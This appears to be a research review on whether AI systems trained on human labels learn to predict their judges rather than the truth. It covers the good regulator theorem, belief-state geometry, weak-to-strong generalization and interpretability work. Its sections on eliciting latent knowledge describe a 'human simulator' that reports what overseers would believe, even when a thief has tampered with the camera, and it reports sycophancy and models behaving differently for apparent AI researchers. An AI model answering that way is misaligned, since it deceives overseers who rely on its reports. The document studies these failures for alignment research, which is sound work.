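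The proof starts by supposing that in some state an optimal regulator sometimes brings about outcome $z_1$ and sometimes $z_2$. Shifting probability towards whichever outcome is already more common would make the outcomes more uneven and so lower their entropy, which is impossible if the regulator is optimal. All its actions in that state must therefore lead to the same outcome, so it can drop all but one of them without affecting the result. This leaves a rule that assigns one action to each state.

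Conant and Ashby call this rule a model of the system, and the theorem is surprising almost entirely because of that word. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) point out in *General agents contain world models* that the rule could assign the same action to every state. Wentworth (2021), in *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem*, notes that a regulator that copied its input would count as a model, and that the proof assumes the regulator knows the system's state perfectly. By this definition, a program that saw the judge's mark and repeated it would count as a model of the judge. Conant and Ashby themselves acknowledged that "model" has so many possible definitions that one could seemingly make almost any such claim true.

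Wentworth then gives conditions under which a regulator does need a model. It must decide optimally, and its information must arrive in two stages, so that it has to store something from the first. It must store as little as possible, and the later information must be able to set many different problems. What the regulator stores is then equivalent to the probabilities of the system's possible states, given the early information. If two sets of probabilities would call for different choices in even one of the problems, the regulator has to store them differently, and to save space it stores nothing else.

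These conditions distinguish predicting labels from predicting a judge's answers to varied questions. Suppose a system reads about a judge's background before learning whether it must predict the judge's mark, the judge's view of who started the lawsuit, or what would change the judge's mind. It must keep whatever bears on any of these. A label predictor always predicts the mark, so it can discard everything that does not affect the mark. In *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*, Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025) prove a more general theorem with a weaker conclusion. An observer can interpret a successful regulator as having beliefs about its surroundings, but the model is part of the observer's interpretation and may be trivial.

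### Agents and world models

Richens and colleagues, who work at Google DeepMind, prove something stronger about agents, systems that choose actions to reach goals. The term "world model" is ambiguous, as *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) complains, but theirs is precise. It is an approximation to every probability $p$ that a given action in a given state leads to a given next state. They assume a finite environment with fixed probabilities, in which the agent can eventually get from any state to any other. Suppose that for every goal with up to $n$ successive parts, the agent's chance of success is at least $1 - \delta$ times the best possible. Then its choices determine an estimate $\hat{p}$ of each such probability, with

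$$|\hat{p} - p| \le \sqrt{\frac{2p\,(1-p)}{(1-\delta)(n-1)}}.$$

For an event that happens half the time and an agent with $\delta = 0.1$, the error is at most 0.105 when $n$ is 51 and 0.033 when $n$ is 501.

The proof works by offering the agent bets. Say an assistant must submit 50 memos of the same kind to a reviewer. It can aim for either at most $k$ approvals or more than $k$, and its first action shows which it has chosen. A competent agent picks the more likely result. If it switches from "more than $k$" to "at most $k$" when $k$ reaches about 35, anyone watching its choices could infer that the reviewer approves about 70 per cent of such memos. In an experiment with 20 states and 5 actions, the recovered probabilities became more accurate as the agent learned to handle longer goals, even though it still failed completely at some of them.

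A label predictor is not an agent of this kind, since it gives one answer and is scored on it immediately during training. A second theorem by Richens and colleagues covers agents whose goals depend only on the immediate result of their first action. Such an agent can be optimal even when nothing about the environment's probabilities can be inferred from its choices. An agent needs a world model only for goals with several steps.

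The theorem adds little for a predictor that outputs probabilities, because those probabilities are already a model of the judge's behaviour. The bets would likewise extract from the assistant only how often the reviewer approves, and nothing about why.

The theorem is more informative about systems that must deal with people over many steps, such as a negotiator or a tutor. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends it to agents that act partly at random and cannot observe everything. This is closer to the situation of such systems, which cannot observe what a client is thinking. The extension also requires the agent to be good at far fewer goals. But people do not fit the assumption of a fixed environment well, since a reviewer who has seen fifty similar memos may well treat the next one differently. Richens and colleagues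 also note that their proof shows only that the agent's policy encodes the information, not that the agent plans with it.

### Belief states in transformers

Language models predict long texts, and the earlier parts of a text give evidence about the person who wrote it. Suppose a text records one judge's marks on a series of summaries. Half of all judges are lenient and call a typical summary "good" 88 per cent of the time, while the harsh half do so 27 per cent of the time. Before the first mark, the best estimate of the probability of "good" is 57 per cent. If the first mark is "bad", the judge is probably harsh (86 per cent), and the estimate for the next summary falls to 35 per cent. After a second "bad", it falls to 28 per cent. Nobody labelled the judge as harsh, but a system that does not track something equivalent to the judge's harshness will have a higher loss.

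Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, study this kind of inference in general. They assume that a process with hidden states generates the tokens. A belief state $\eta$ lists the probability of each hidden state given the tokens so far, and after a new token $x$ the ideal observer updates it to

$$\eta' = \frac{\eta\, T^{(x)}}{\eta\, T^{(x)} \mathbf{1}},$$

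where each entry of $T^{(x)}$ is the probability of emitting $x$ while moving from one hidden state to another, and the denominator makes the new probabilities add up to one. For the judge whose type never changes, this reduces to the calculation above.

They trained a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, on tokens from a process with three hidden states. The ideal belief states for this process form a fractal when plotted. They then fitted a linear map from the network's 64 internal numbers to the belief states, and the map's output reproduced the fractal. When they shuffled which belief state went with which input, the pattern collapsed, so the fitting procedure had not created it.

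A second process emits two random bits and then a third that depends on whether they differ. Some of its 36 belief states imply the same prediction for the next token but different predictions for later ones, and the network still represented these states differently. Distances between its internal representations closely matched distances between belief states ($R^2 = 0.95$) and matched differences in next-token prediction much less well ($R^2 = 0.31$). The theory predicts this, because a distinction that does not affect the next token may matter ten tokens later, and a system that has discarded it will then predict worse.

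Shai and colleagues briefly apply the idea to people. If many users contributed to the training text, a model has to infer from the context which user is writing and what state that user is in. This is the best theoretical support for the third premise, at least for base models. However, the experiments used only three to five hidden states and two or three different tokens, and the researchers did not test whether the networks use the belief states to make their updates. An exact belief state for real language would not fit inside the network, so any representation has to be compressed.

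The theory also limits what the system must represent. Infinitely many hidden processes can generate the same tokens, and the best predictor needs to distinguish histories only if they lead to different futures. If generous judges and careless judges always produced the same marks, a perfect predictor could treat them as one type.

### Whether psychology is the economical description

None of these results directly supports the fourth premise, because they concern what information a system keeps, not how it organises it. The case for a structured model has to be that it is more compact. Ten yes-or-no circumstances can combine in 1,024 ways, which is a lot to learn one by one. If each circumstance raises or lowers the judge's approval by a fixed amount, ten coefficients are enough and psychology is unnecessary. But circumstances may interact, as when a note about padding matters only to judges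 who trust the note's author. In that case, a model that represents the judge's beliefs can be much shorter than a list of exceptions.

Wentworth has a more general reason to expect structure. Neural networks that learn to predict images often develop a simple internal feature for trees, although trees are very complicated. He thinks this happens because "tree" summarises what matters, from a distance, about a mass of molecules, and a system with limited capacity cannot track the molecules themselves. He expects the concept of a human to be useful in the same way, and human values to be one component of that concept. He gave a 70 per cent chance that a broad class of systems trained for prediction end up with a simple representation of human values, though he admitted that values are not quite like trees because they are a property of an object rather than an object.

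The analogy is much more persuasive for a base model, which is trained on text about people in every kind of situation, than for a network trained only on summaries and marks. But developers usually build reward models from language models that have already been trained on a great deal of text. If such a model already has a reusable representation of what readers believe and overlook, training on the labels only has to connect that representation to the output, not build it. So a label predictor could contain a structured model of the judge even though a few coefficients would have been enough to fit its labels.

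### How accurate the predictions must be

Yudkowsky and Paul Christiano, another AI safety researcher, disagreed about how low the loss must be in a 2015 exchange on the website Arbital. Christiano argued that anyone with an AI system that works well under a person's instructions could build one that works well with minimal human involvement, by having it predict what the person would say. His weak claim was that the new system would fail catastrophically only if it made an inaccurate prediction or the original system would have failed catastrophically too. His strong claim was that, with a sensible person, the inaccurate prediction would have to be one that "seems obviously and badly wrong".

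Yudkowsky (2015) mostly accepted the weak claim but thought that most systems worth building would fail to predict people reliably at some of the most critical moments. He thought complete coverage might require examining a programmer's brain at the molecular level. He objected to the strong claim with an example in which a person can see into ten barrels and an AI system cannot. The first nine contain red balls, and the person says "red" each time. The tenth contains white balls, but the system predicts "red". The person is appalled by what seems an obvious mistake, but nothing in the earlier answers could have prevented it. Low loss on past judgements therefore guarantees little when a new case depends on something that did not vary in the earlier cases.

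Yudkowsky also worried that small errors could add up. A person might raise some important objection in about one round of instructions out of a hundred. Predicting no objection is reasonable in any single round, but a hundred rounds without it could be disastrous. He expected Christiano to reply that a good predictor would assign the objection a higher probability as the rounds went by, and answered that a system with partial coverage might well miss this.

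Log loss gives only weak protection here. A system that gives the objection zero probability receives an unlimited penalty when it comes, but a system that puts the probability at 0.1 per cent when it is really 1 per cent loses only an extra 0.02 bits per round on average, less than a quarter of what the length bias was worth. Yet over a hundred independent rounds, the real person would have a 63 per cent chance of objecting at least once, while a simulation drawn from the system's predictions would have a chance of under 10 per cent.

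## Learning what is true or learning what the judge will say

Suppose a system can check whether a summary is accurate and can also predict how a reader will judge it. When asked about a summary, it could report either what it found or what it expects the reader to say. If the people who labelled the training data caught every summary that reversed who sued whom, both methods give the same answers on those summaries and get the same loss. The methods differ only on summaries with errors that readers would miss, which is where people most need the system's help.

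Paul Christiano names the two methods in *A naive alignment strategy and optimism about generalization*. Under the intended policy, a system answers with what it has worked out to be true. Under the instrumental policy, it gives whatever answer will get a low loss, usually the one it predicts the judge would give or approve. It therefore gives correct answers only where the judge can recognise them. Christiano's example is a system that invests money and answers questions about the world. If it buys shares because it has inferred that a merger is coming, its owner wants to hear about the merger. But the owner can train it only on questions that people can answer reliably, and both policies do well on those.

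### The diamond and the camera

Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021), in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, imagine an AI system that operates a vault protecting a diamond. Its predictor takes the camera footage so far and a proposed sequence of actions, and predicts what the camera will show next. The system then searches for actions whose predicted video looks good to people. Many of these sequences are too complicated for anyone to follow, and some produce a video of a safe diamond only because a thief has put a screen in front of the camera. To predict that video, the predictor must somehow have represented the tampering. The engineers therefore add a second output, the reporter, which uses the predictor's internal computation to answer questions such as whether the diamond is still on its pedestal.

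They train the reporter on scenes simple enough for people to label correctly, in which any tampering is obvious. At least two reporters would fit these labels. The direct translator, which follows the intended policy, converts the predictor's information about the scene into human terms. For instance, if the predictor records what is at each point in space, the translator finds the diamond's position and reports "in the vault" or "in the thief's bag". The human simulator, which follows the instrumental policy, uses only the actions and the predicted video to predict what a person who saw them would believe, and reports that.

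| Is the diamond still on the pedestal? | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|
| Training: nobody touches it | Yes | Yes |
| Training: a thief takes it in full view | No | No |
| Later: a thief takes it behind a screen that shows the diamond | No | Yes |

The camera may show exactly the same thing in the first and last cases. According to the Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results*, a human simulator has to give the same answer whenever the observations are the same, while a direct translator can tell the two cases apart.

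### Why training may favour the instrumental policy

Christiano's first reason is that the instrumental policy reproduces judges' predictable mistakes and so gets a lower loss.

His second reason is that a system that already predicts people contains most of what the instrumental policy needs. The system only has to find the part of its world model that represents the answer a person would write down. The intended policy needs rules for translating the system's concepts into ordinary language, and these rules may be long. Christiano once illustrated the difference with made-up figures of 1,000 bits to specify the instrumental policy and 10,000 bits for the intended one.

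A shorter specification gives a fixed advantage, whereas the advantage from copying mistakes grows with every label. If judges are wrong on 1 per cent of items, and the instrumental policy predicts exactly which ones, the intended policy can at best assign a probability of 0.99 to the correct label and 0.01 to the incorrect one. Its log loss then averages 0.081 bits per label. Reversing Christiano's figures would make the intended policy simpler by 9,000 bits. Training that traded one bit of specification against one bit of log loss would still select the instrumental policy after about 111,000 labels. Real training doesn't make this trade at an exact rate, but the calculation shows why a small error rate matters in a large dataset.

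A system might learn to copy people's reasoning even if it had no earlier use for a model of them. Christiano sets this out in *Answering questions honestly given world model mismatches*. Let $\omega$ be the observations, $s$ a state of the world as people conceive it, and $s'$ a state as the system conceives it. For a question $q$, the two answers are

$$\text{HumanAnswer} = \text{Answer}\big(q,\; P(s \mid \omega)\big),$$

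$$\text{IntendedAnswer} = \text{Answer}\big(q,\; c\,(P'(s' \mid \omega))\big).$$

The first requires the human world model $P$, and the second requires a translation $c$ from the system's concepts to human ones. Christiano suggests that people may have arrived at $P$ by looking for simple models that fit ordinary experience. If so, a learner that favours simplicity will find $P$ easily. Nothing similar guarantees that $c$ is simple.

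He did not find this argument very solid, and he lists the hope that $c$ is simple after all among the possible ways out. Many machine-learning researchers he had talked to expected capable enough models to report their beliefs honestly. Their view has some merit, since the predictor has already done the hard part, which is finding out what happened, and honest reporting may be a natural way to use it.

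### Preferences and procedures for evaluating them

The same problem arises when people want a system to learn their values. Kumar and Garrabrant distinguish actual preferences, which are what people want on reflection, from procedures for evaluating them, such as approval or what looks good after a short inspection. Labels come from the procedures. Kumar and Garrabrant compare this to an exam, where the score measures knowledge if the student studies the material. If the student studies past papers instead, the score measures skill at passing exams, and the higher it is, the less it reflects what the student knows.

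This is a problem for John Wentworth's hope that a system trained for prediction will already have a simple concept of human values, which labels could pick out. A commenter on his essay objected that such a system would also have concepts of what people say about values, probably a separate one for each of several groups. If the labels record what people say, those concepts will fit the labels better than the concept of values does, and the more such concepts the system has, the more likely it is that one of them fits best. Wentworth agreed, and said this was basically why he gave the approach only a 10 to 20 per cent chance of working, even assuming that the simple concept of values exists.

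### Whether better labels can separate the two

An obvious remedy is to add cases where the judge would be wrong but somebody else knows the answer. Christiano and colleagues consider having a trusted person operate the vault and try to fool the observers. Suppose people could think of a hundred flaws in the camera software. The operator exploits flaw 9, but an observer who thinks only of flaws 12, 17 and 90 sees nothing wrong. If the operator supplies the label, a reporter that simulates the observer gets this case wrong.

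However, a reporter could instead simulate a more thorough observer who checks for all hundred flaws. This reporter would fit the operator's labels as well as the direct translator does, but would still miss tampering that relied on physics nobody understands. AI assistants would help the labellers recognise more, but training might give the predictor new knowledge faster than any assistant could explain it to them.

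Christiano has also proposed labelling some items twice, once by a simple process and once by a more careful one, and including cases where the careful process catches an error. A system that predicts the simple process would then not fit the data, but one that predicts the careful process still would. The plan therefore works only if modelling the careful process is harder than reporting the truth. Christiano hoped to ensure this by having the careful process involve AI systems as large as the one being trained, since a system cannot easily simulate something its own size. *Answering questions honestly instead of predicting human answers*, which came out of later work with Christiano, reports numerous problems with the proposal and ways to patch some of them.

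If labels cannot separate the policies, a penalty based on how the reporter works might do so. Christiano and colleagues first consider penalising complexity. A human simulator has to contain a person's whole model of the world to answer even one question, while a translator needs only the rules for the concepts in that question. The penalty therefore favours the translator when the system's concepts are close to human ones. But the translator gets longer as those concepts become stranger, and it could end up longer than the simulator, whose length depends only on the human model. If a predictor tracked atoms rather than objects, for example, the translator might need a very long set of rules to work out how many people are in a room.

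They found a penalty on computing time more promising. The simulator has to run through a person's reasoning for each question, whereas the translator can reuse inferences the predictor has already made. The penalty fails if simulating a person's reasoning about the training scenes takes little computation, but they could not rule out a dataset hard enough to give the translator a lasting advantage.

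They also consider penalising reporters that depend on late stages of the predictor's computation. The translator can answer once the predictor has computed that the thief takes the diamond, while the simulator usually has to wait for the predicted video. Their counterexample is a thief who first disables the camera and steals the diamond only if nobody can find out. The predictor can then compute what people will believe before it computes whether the thief will steal the diamond.

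Christiano and colleagues reject a method if they can describe one plausible case in which it fails, because they want methods that keep working however capable AI systems become. Their counterexamples show that training is not guaranteed to produce a direct translator, but they are much weaker evidence about how often it would.

### Hiding information about people

If reusing a model of people makes the instrumental policy easy to learn, engineers could try to keep such a model out of the system. Christiano expected information about people to leak in anyway. Anything people have made contains information about how they think and which concepts they find natural. The training questions and answers also contain information about how people see the world, which may be enough for a system to learn to reason from observations as they do. He thought that if only some of this information leaked,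 a system might learn something between the two policies.

It would also be hard to check that the information was gone. One could train a probe to extract facts about people from the system and penalise the system whenever the probe succeeded. But the probe might learn the facts during its own training, so its success would not show that the system had stored them. A probe with too little time or computing power to learn the facts might miss any that the system stored in a disguised form.

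Christiano worried more broadly about any safety method that depends on hiding a fixed set of facts from an increasingly sophisticated learner. He preferred to look for methods that work even when a system models people well, though he might return to hiding facts if those failed. Kumar and Garrabrant are more favourable to avoiding human models, and note that an AI trained in a virtual world is much less likely to develop them than one trained on human text and video. That helps little with a task like summarising, which requires a system to understand human text.

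### Which explanation models choose when both fit

*Deep Value Benchmark* (Ashkinaze, Shen and colleagues, 2025) tests what language models infer from choices that have two equally good explanations. The prompt shows a user repeatedly choosing, for example, an assistant that avoids harm and writes formally over one that is fair and writes informally. The model then predicts whether the same user would choose a fair, formal assistant or a harmless, informal one. The first answer follows the shallow preference for formality, and the second follows the deeper value of avoiding harm.

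In more than 100,000 trials, nine models from Google, OpenAI and Meta chose according to the deeper value 30 per cent of the time. Every model scored below the 50 per cent expected by chance. Larger models did slightly worse overall than smaller ones, and showing the models up to 40 examples of the user's choices made almost no difference. Asking them to reason step by step lowered the rate to 25 per cent. Explicit instructions to follow the deeper value raised it only to 33 per cent.

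The baseline figure is hard to interpret because the examples fit both explanations, and a preference for formal language is a reasonable guess. The result with explicit instructions is more informative because those instructions removed the ambiguity. Models could usually match options to values when told which values were involved, so Ashkinaze and colleagues suspect that models struggle to infer a value from choices. Their human participants were also told the value before predicting choices, and were right 91 per cent of the time. This shows that the options expressed the intended values, but not how often people would infer those values from the examples alone. The models date from 2025 or earlier and learned only from their prompts, without further training. The benchmark tests which of two patterns a model extends when the data support both. This is related to whether a model learns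 a judge's mistakes, but a shallow preference is not the same as a mistake.

### Strong students and weak supervisors

A more direct test needs labels with known mistakes. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, used a small language model in place of the fallible human. They trained the small model on correct answers, had it label new items, and trained a much larger model on those labels. They then trained another copy of the large model on correct labels to find out how well it could do. Their main measure was the share of the performance gap that the student recovered:

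$$\text{PGR} = \frac{\text{student} - \text{supervisor}}{\text{ceiling} - \text{supervisor}}.$$

A student that copies its supervisor perfectly scores 0, and one that does as well as if it had been trained on the correct labels scores 1. If the supervisor is right 60 per cent of the time, the student 75 per cent, and the same model trained on correct labels 90 per cent, the student has recovered half the gap and scores 0.5.

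Students beat their supervisors in almost every setting. When a GPT-2-level model supervised GPT-4 on standard language tasks, the student typically recovered about half the gap. Results on chess puzzles were mixed. On the task closest to this report's subject, predicting which of two chatbot answers people prefer, students usually recovered only about 10 per cent of the gap.

The students also copied some mistakes. Their rate of agreement with their supervisors was often higher than the supervisors' accuracy, so they must have shared some errors. When the student was much larger than its supervisor, accuracy often rose early in training and then fell as the student fitted the supervisor's labels more closely. On the language tasks, stopping at the best moment recovered 15 percentage points more of the performance gap than training to the end, although finding that moment required the correct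 labels. Yet larger students agreed with their supervisors' errors less than smaller students did, despite having more capacity to imitate them.

Burns and colleagues reduced the copying by adding a term to the loss that rewarded the student for confidence in its own predictions, even when they contradicted the labels. With the weakest supervisor and the largest student, the median share recovered on language tasks rose from about 25 to nearly 80 per cent. In a few settings, the student matched the correct answers more often than it matched the labels it had trained on.

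These results show that a model trained on flawed labels does not necessarily copy the labeller. But as Burns and colleagues acknowledge, the experiments differ from human supervision in two ways that make the results optimistic. The students had probably not learned features useful for imitating a small language model, whereas future systems will probably have prominent representations of human behaviour. The students had also been trained on human text written at the level of performance the experiment was trying to recover, and humans cannot provide such text for superhuman work.

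Later theory suggests that the first difference matters. According to *Accuracy Is Not Value* (2026), a student inherits the errors it can represent and may filter out the rest. *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) describes earlier explanations in which the student has greater capacity than its teacher, faces stronger constraints in training, or stops training before it absorbs the teacher's errors. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) also warns against training a student for too long on weak labels. A model trained on human text can presumably represent many human errors, and developers have an incentive to train it on as many human labels as they can afford.

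### Training without human labels

Another response is to leave the judge's labels out altogether. Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, have a base model label its own training data. Their algorithm searches for a set of labels with a high score

$$U = \alpha \sum_i \log P(y_i \mid x_i, \text{all other labelled items}) - I,$$

where $P$ is the base model's probability, $I$ counts logical contradictions and $\alpha$ sets the balance between the two terms. The first term is high when the model can predict each label from the rest, as it can when they all follow one concept it has already learned. The second discourages trivial solutions such as labelling every item "true". The search starts from a few random labels, typically eight, and adds or revises one label at a time.

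On a test of common misconceptions, a model trained on these labels was right 90.9 per cent of the time, compared with 92.0 per cent for one trained on correct labels. So the most coherent labelling seems to have followed the truth rather than popular belief. The method also did well at identifying which of two blog posts a man had written, a task where models surpass people. It was right about 80 per cent of the time, while human annotators were right 60 per cent of the time.

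The method also beat training on human labels at predicting which of two chatbot answers is more helpful and harmless, by 68.0 to 65.5 per cent. But the "correct" answer was the majority vote of four people, so the result doesn't show whether the method avoids mistakes that most people share. Wen and colleagues then trained an assistant based on Claude 4 Sonnet with a reward model that used no human labels. When scored by another reward model, the assistant did as well on average as a version trained with human labels, with better results on chat and safety and worse ones on mathematics and coding.

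The algorithm finds whatever concept stands out to the base model. Wen and colleagues showed this by testing it on an invented preference for poems that mention the sun, where it did no better than guessing. *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) analyses such methods as a search for the behaviour that is jointly most likely under the pretrained model. If so, the search itself cannot distinguish the truth from a widespread false belief that is equally likely under the model.

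Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, looked for this failure. They took mathematics problems with one correct and one incorrect solution and added a note to the prompt saying that some character agreed with one of the two solutions, chosen at random. In another test, a model had to judge whether statements with a recognisable political leaning were factually correct. Most methods found the more prominent feature instead of the one the prompt asked for, and on the political statements the more prominent feature was the leaning.

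Canavan and colleagues tested a method related to Wen and colleagues' full search, which they did not run. The related method needs less compute and had produced labels of similar accuracy. They also trained a probe on easy, correctly labelled comparisons of numbers, hoping it would also work on harder questions, much as the engineers hope with the diamond. No method was reliable, and combining methods only partly helped. The experiments with competing features used a small model, Llama 3.1 8B, so stronger models might do better.

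### Telling the system who is judging

In *Evaluation-Conditioned Training*, Harris, Corra and colleagues (2026) keep the flawed feedback but state in each training example how reliable or biased its judge is, which is information an ordinary reward model lacks. After training, the prompt describes an ideal judge that never appeared in the training data. They hope the system will learn how judges' flaws affect rewards and then extrapolate to a judge that has none.

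In one experiment, a model had to label proposed answers to single-digit additions as correct or incorrect. Rejecting a wrong answer always earned a reward of 1. Accepting one earned between 0.5 and 1.5, depending on how suggestible the judge was, which the prompt stated. When the prompt at test time described a judge who was not suggestible at all, the model accepted 21.6 per cent of wrong answers, compared with 47.9 per cent for a model trained without descriptions of the judge. A model trained with shuffled descriptions did no better than the one trained without them, so the extra text alone did not explain the improvement.

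In a second experiment, Harris and colleagues trained a model on political answers described as progressive or conservative, then asked it for unbiased ones. Another language model rated 64.8 per cent of its answers even-handed, up from 49.8 per cent when the training data lacked the descriptions. The original model, not trained on the slanted answers, scored 82.0 per cent, so the descriptions offset only part of the slanted data's effect.

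These demonstrations are small, and in three of the nine arithmetic runs the model stayed as sycophantic as before. They also cannot show which policy the successful models learned, because in single-digit addition the true answer is also the one an imagined perfect judge would give. On a hard question, a system could still follow the instrumental policy, answering this prompt by predicting what people think an ideal judge would say.

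## What trained models have been found to represent about people

A system can answer by predicting its judge only if it has enough information about the judge. Researchers have looked for information about people in language models either by reading and editing the models' internal activity or by comparing the models' predictions with what people do. Most of the work on internal activity concerns characters in stories and users of chatbots. Of the subjects studied closely, these are the most similar to the judges in the earlier sections.

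### What a character in a story believes

A false-belief test checks whether someone can separate what another person believes from what is true. *Language Models Represent Beliefs of Self and Others* (Zhu, Zhang and Wang, 2024) uses the example of a barista called Noor who fills a pitcher with oat milk, which a colleague then swaps for almond milk. Noor believes the pitcher contains almond milk if she sees the swap, but still believes it contains oat milk if she doesn't.

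Zhu and colleagues gave Mistral-7B, a small language model, such stories, each followed by a statement about what the pitcher contains. They trained probes on the model's attention heads, the components that move information from one word to another. One set of probes predicted whether the statement was true, and these worked on many heads. Another set predicted whether Noor would think it true. These did no better than chance on most heads, but they were over 80 per cent accurate on a group of heads in the middle layers.

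They then edited the activity of the most informative heads, pushing it towards the pattern for false statements that the character believes. They did the same with a second model, DeepSeek-7B. The table gives the percentage of questions each model answered correctly.

| Model | Character sees the change | Character does not see it | Both versions correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 95 | 33 | 31 |
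| Mistral-7B, edited | 85 | 66 | 58 |
| DeepSeek-7B | 73 | 47 | 37 |
| DeepSeek-7B, edited | 63 | 74 | 38 |

Random edits made almost no difference, so the models do seem to use the information. But the last column suggests that the edit made Mistral's answers depend more on what the character saw, while it mostly pushed DeepSeek towards the out-of-date answer. A model that gets exactly one version of a story right has given the same answer to both, so it has ignored what the character saw. Leaving aside a few invalid answers, the figures imply that Mistral did this for about 66 per cent of stories before the edit and 35 per cent after it. For DeepSeek the share rose from 46 to 61 per cent.

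A model that relied on a surface regularity could pass this test too. The two versions differ only in whether Noor sees the swap, so the model could simply pick the original contents whenever the text contains "does not see". Zhu and colleagues have some evidence against such a simple rule. They applied the same edit to a harder task, in which the story leaves out what the character saw and the model has to infer the belief from the character's actions. Mistral's accuracy on false beliefs rose from 22 to 38 per cent, but its accuracy on true beliefs fell from 91 to 73 per cent.

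Prakash, Shapira and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs*, worked out more of the procedure, mainly in the much larger Llama-3-70B. In a typical story, Bob fills a bottle with beer, then Carla fills a cup with coffee, and neither can see what the other is doing. The model is asked what Carla believes the cup contains. According to the paper, it answers in four steps.

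1. It marks each character, container and drink as the first or second of its kind in the story.
2. At the word "coffee", it stores the marks for Carla, the cup and the coffee together.
3. When the question mentions Carla and the cup, it uses their marks to find the mark of the drink that goes with them.
4. It uses that mark to fetch the word "coffee".

The third and fourth steps work like pointers in a computer program, which hold the location of data instead of the data itself. To test this, Prakash and colleagues ran a second story in which Carla comes first and pours tea. They took the model's activity just before it answered in the second story and copied it into the same place in the first. Copying from the later layers changed the answer from "coffee" to "tea" in all 80 cases. Copying from somewhat earlier layers changed it to "beer", which is wrong in both stories. This is what we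 would expect if, at that stage, the model holds only a pointer to the first drink, which is beer in the original story. It is hard to see how a learned association between Carla and coffee could produce the same result.

When a story also states that one character can watch the other, the model appears to store a marker for this relation and use it to look up what the other character did. Copying in the model's internal activity from a sentence saying that a character can watch changed the answer from "unknown" to the correct drink.

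This is the best evidence that a language model contains part of a structured psychological model. The language model represents who acted, who watched and what happened separately, and changing one of these representations changes the belief it attributes to a character. The structure covers very little psychology, though. Characters in these stories believe whatever they did or saw, and none of them forgets, misreads or wants anything in particular. Prakash and colleagues studied only stories that the model had answered correctly, and their prompt instructed it to answer "unknown" when a character was unaware of something. Other researchers have found similar marks where language models keep track of objects and their properties, so the model may be using the same general mechanism for beliefs and have none specific to minds.

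Representations of belief also seem fragile. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, describes work by Bortoletto and colleagues on several families of models. When the prompt changed, the models' representations of what was true stayed fairly stable, but their representations of what others believed shifted, even when the change should not have mattered. The survey adds that a model may correctly state what someone believes and then fail to act accordingly.

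Newer models do much better when questions are reworded. *Reinforcing Human Behavior Simulation via Verbal Feedback* (Sun, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) used 600 false-belief questions paraphrased to remove surface cues. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 scored 0.88 out of 1 on these, and 0.70 on a harder test with deception and beliefs about other people's beliefs. A model with 8 billion parameters improved from 0.68 to 0.93 on the paraphrased questions after training with written feedback on several kinds of social task, including about 6,000 paraphrased questions of the same type. Since practice helps this much, a high score may partly reflect familiarity with the format.

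### What kind of person the user is

A chatbot's user is more like a judge than Noor is, because developers train chatbots to give answers that people like. Chen, Wu and colleagues (2024) looked for representations of the user's age, gender, education and social class in LLaMa2Chat-13B (*Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI*). They had language models write thousands of conversations while playing users such as an elderly person or a child. Probes trained on the chatbot's internal activity identified these attributes in new conversations of this kind with 94 to 98 per cent accuracy.

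The researchers then edited the chatbot's representation of each user attribute while it answered 30 questions, such as how to style one's hair for a formal event. They produced two answers to each question under opposite edits, and GPT-4 correctly identified which answer was meant for which type of user 93 to 100 per cent of the time. When asked about travel to Hawaii, the chatbot at first suggested both direct and connecting flights. After an edit that made it represent the user as poor, it claimed there were no direct flights.

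The chatbot uses this information, but tests on invented conversations may overstate how well probes can detect it. In *User Model Extraction via Belief Self-Distillation*, Holmov, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained probes on prompts that contained an explicit cue about the user. On Llama-3.1-8B, these probes scored 0.99 out of 1 on similar prompts but 0.43 on natural conversations.

Their own method starts from real conversations. They ask the model multiple-choice questions about the user, covering 13 attributes that include income, emotional state and intent. They then compress the model's internal state to 128 numbers and insert these into a second copy of the model that was not given the conversation. Training adjusts the compression until the second copy's answers match the first's. The method therefore recovers the model's answers about the user, whether or not they are correct.

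Editing the 128 numbers changed the targeted answer about the user in 78 per cent of trials on Llama, compared with 13 per cent for random edits of the same size. The edits also changed 37 per cent of the answers about other attributes, so the attributes are not represented entirely separately. Four attributes lay along almost the same direction: hostile rather than friendly interaction, distrust of AI, intolerance of errors and bad intent. Edits along this direction affected how often the model refused harmful requests, while edits to the user's gender affected refusals no more than random edits did.

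Holmov and colleagues found something closer to a latent variable, like the strictness of a judge, than to a structured psychological model. It is one number that sums up how far the user seems to be an adversary. A structured model would have to separate a rude user with a harmless aim from a polite one with a harmful aim. The researchers tested only three models, all with 7 or 8 billion parameters, and larger models may draw finer distinctions.

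*User awareness in frontier models*, by Zhong, Raghunathan and colleagues, reports that larger models, including Claude Sonnet 5, can behave differently when the user appears to be a well-known AI researcher. For instance, they may express less confidence about their own behaviour or show less suspicion of a potentially harmful request. The effects vary by model and by researcher. A learned link between certain names and a certain way of answering would be enough to explain them.

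### Emotions and personas

In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) studied Claude Sonnet 4.5 at Anthropic, which developed the model. They had the model write short stories, each about a character who feels one of 171 emotions. To get a direction, or vector, for each emotion, they averaged the model's internal activity over that emotion's stories and subtracted the average for all emotions.

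These vectors respond to more than emotional words. In one prompt, a user has taken Tylenol, feels great and asks for help getting more. Raising the dose from 1,000 to 8,000 milligrams increased the activity of the "terrified" vector in the later layers, even though only one digit changed and the user expressed no fear. The model must have combined the number with the rest of the message. The vectors' overall arrangement is weaker evidence. Its main dimension correlates at 0.81 with people's ratings of how pleasant emotions are, but Sofroniew and colleagues expect simple word statistics to produce something similar.

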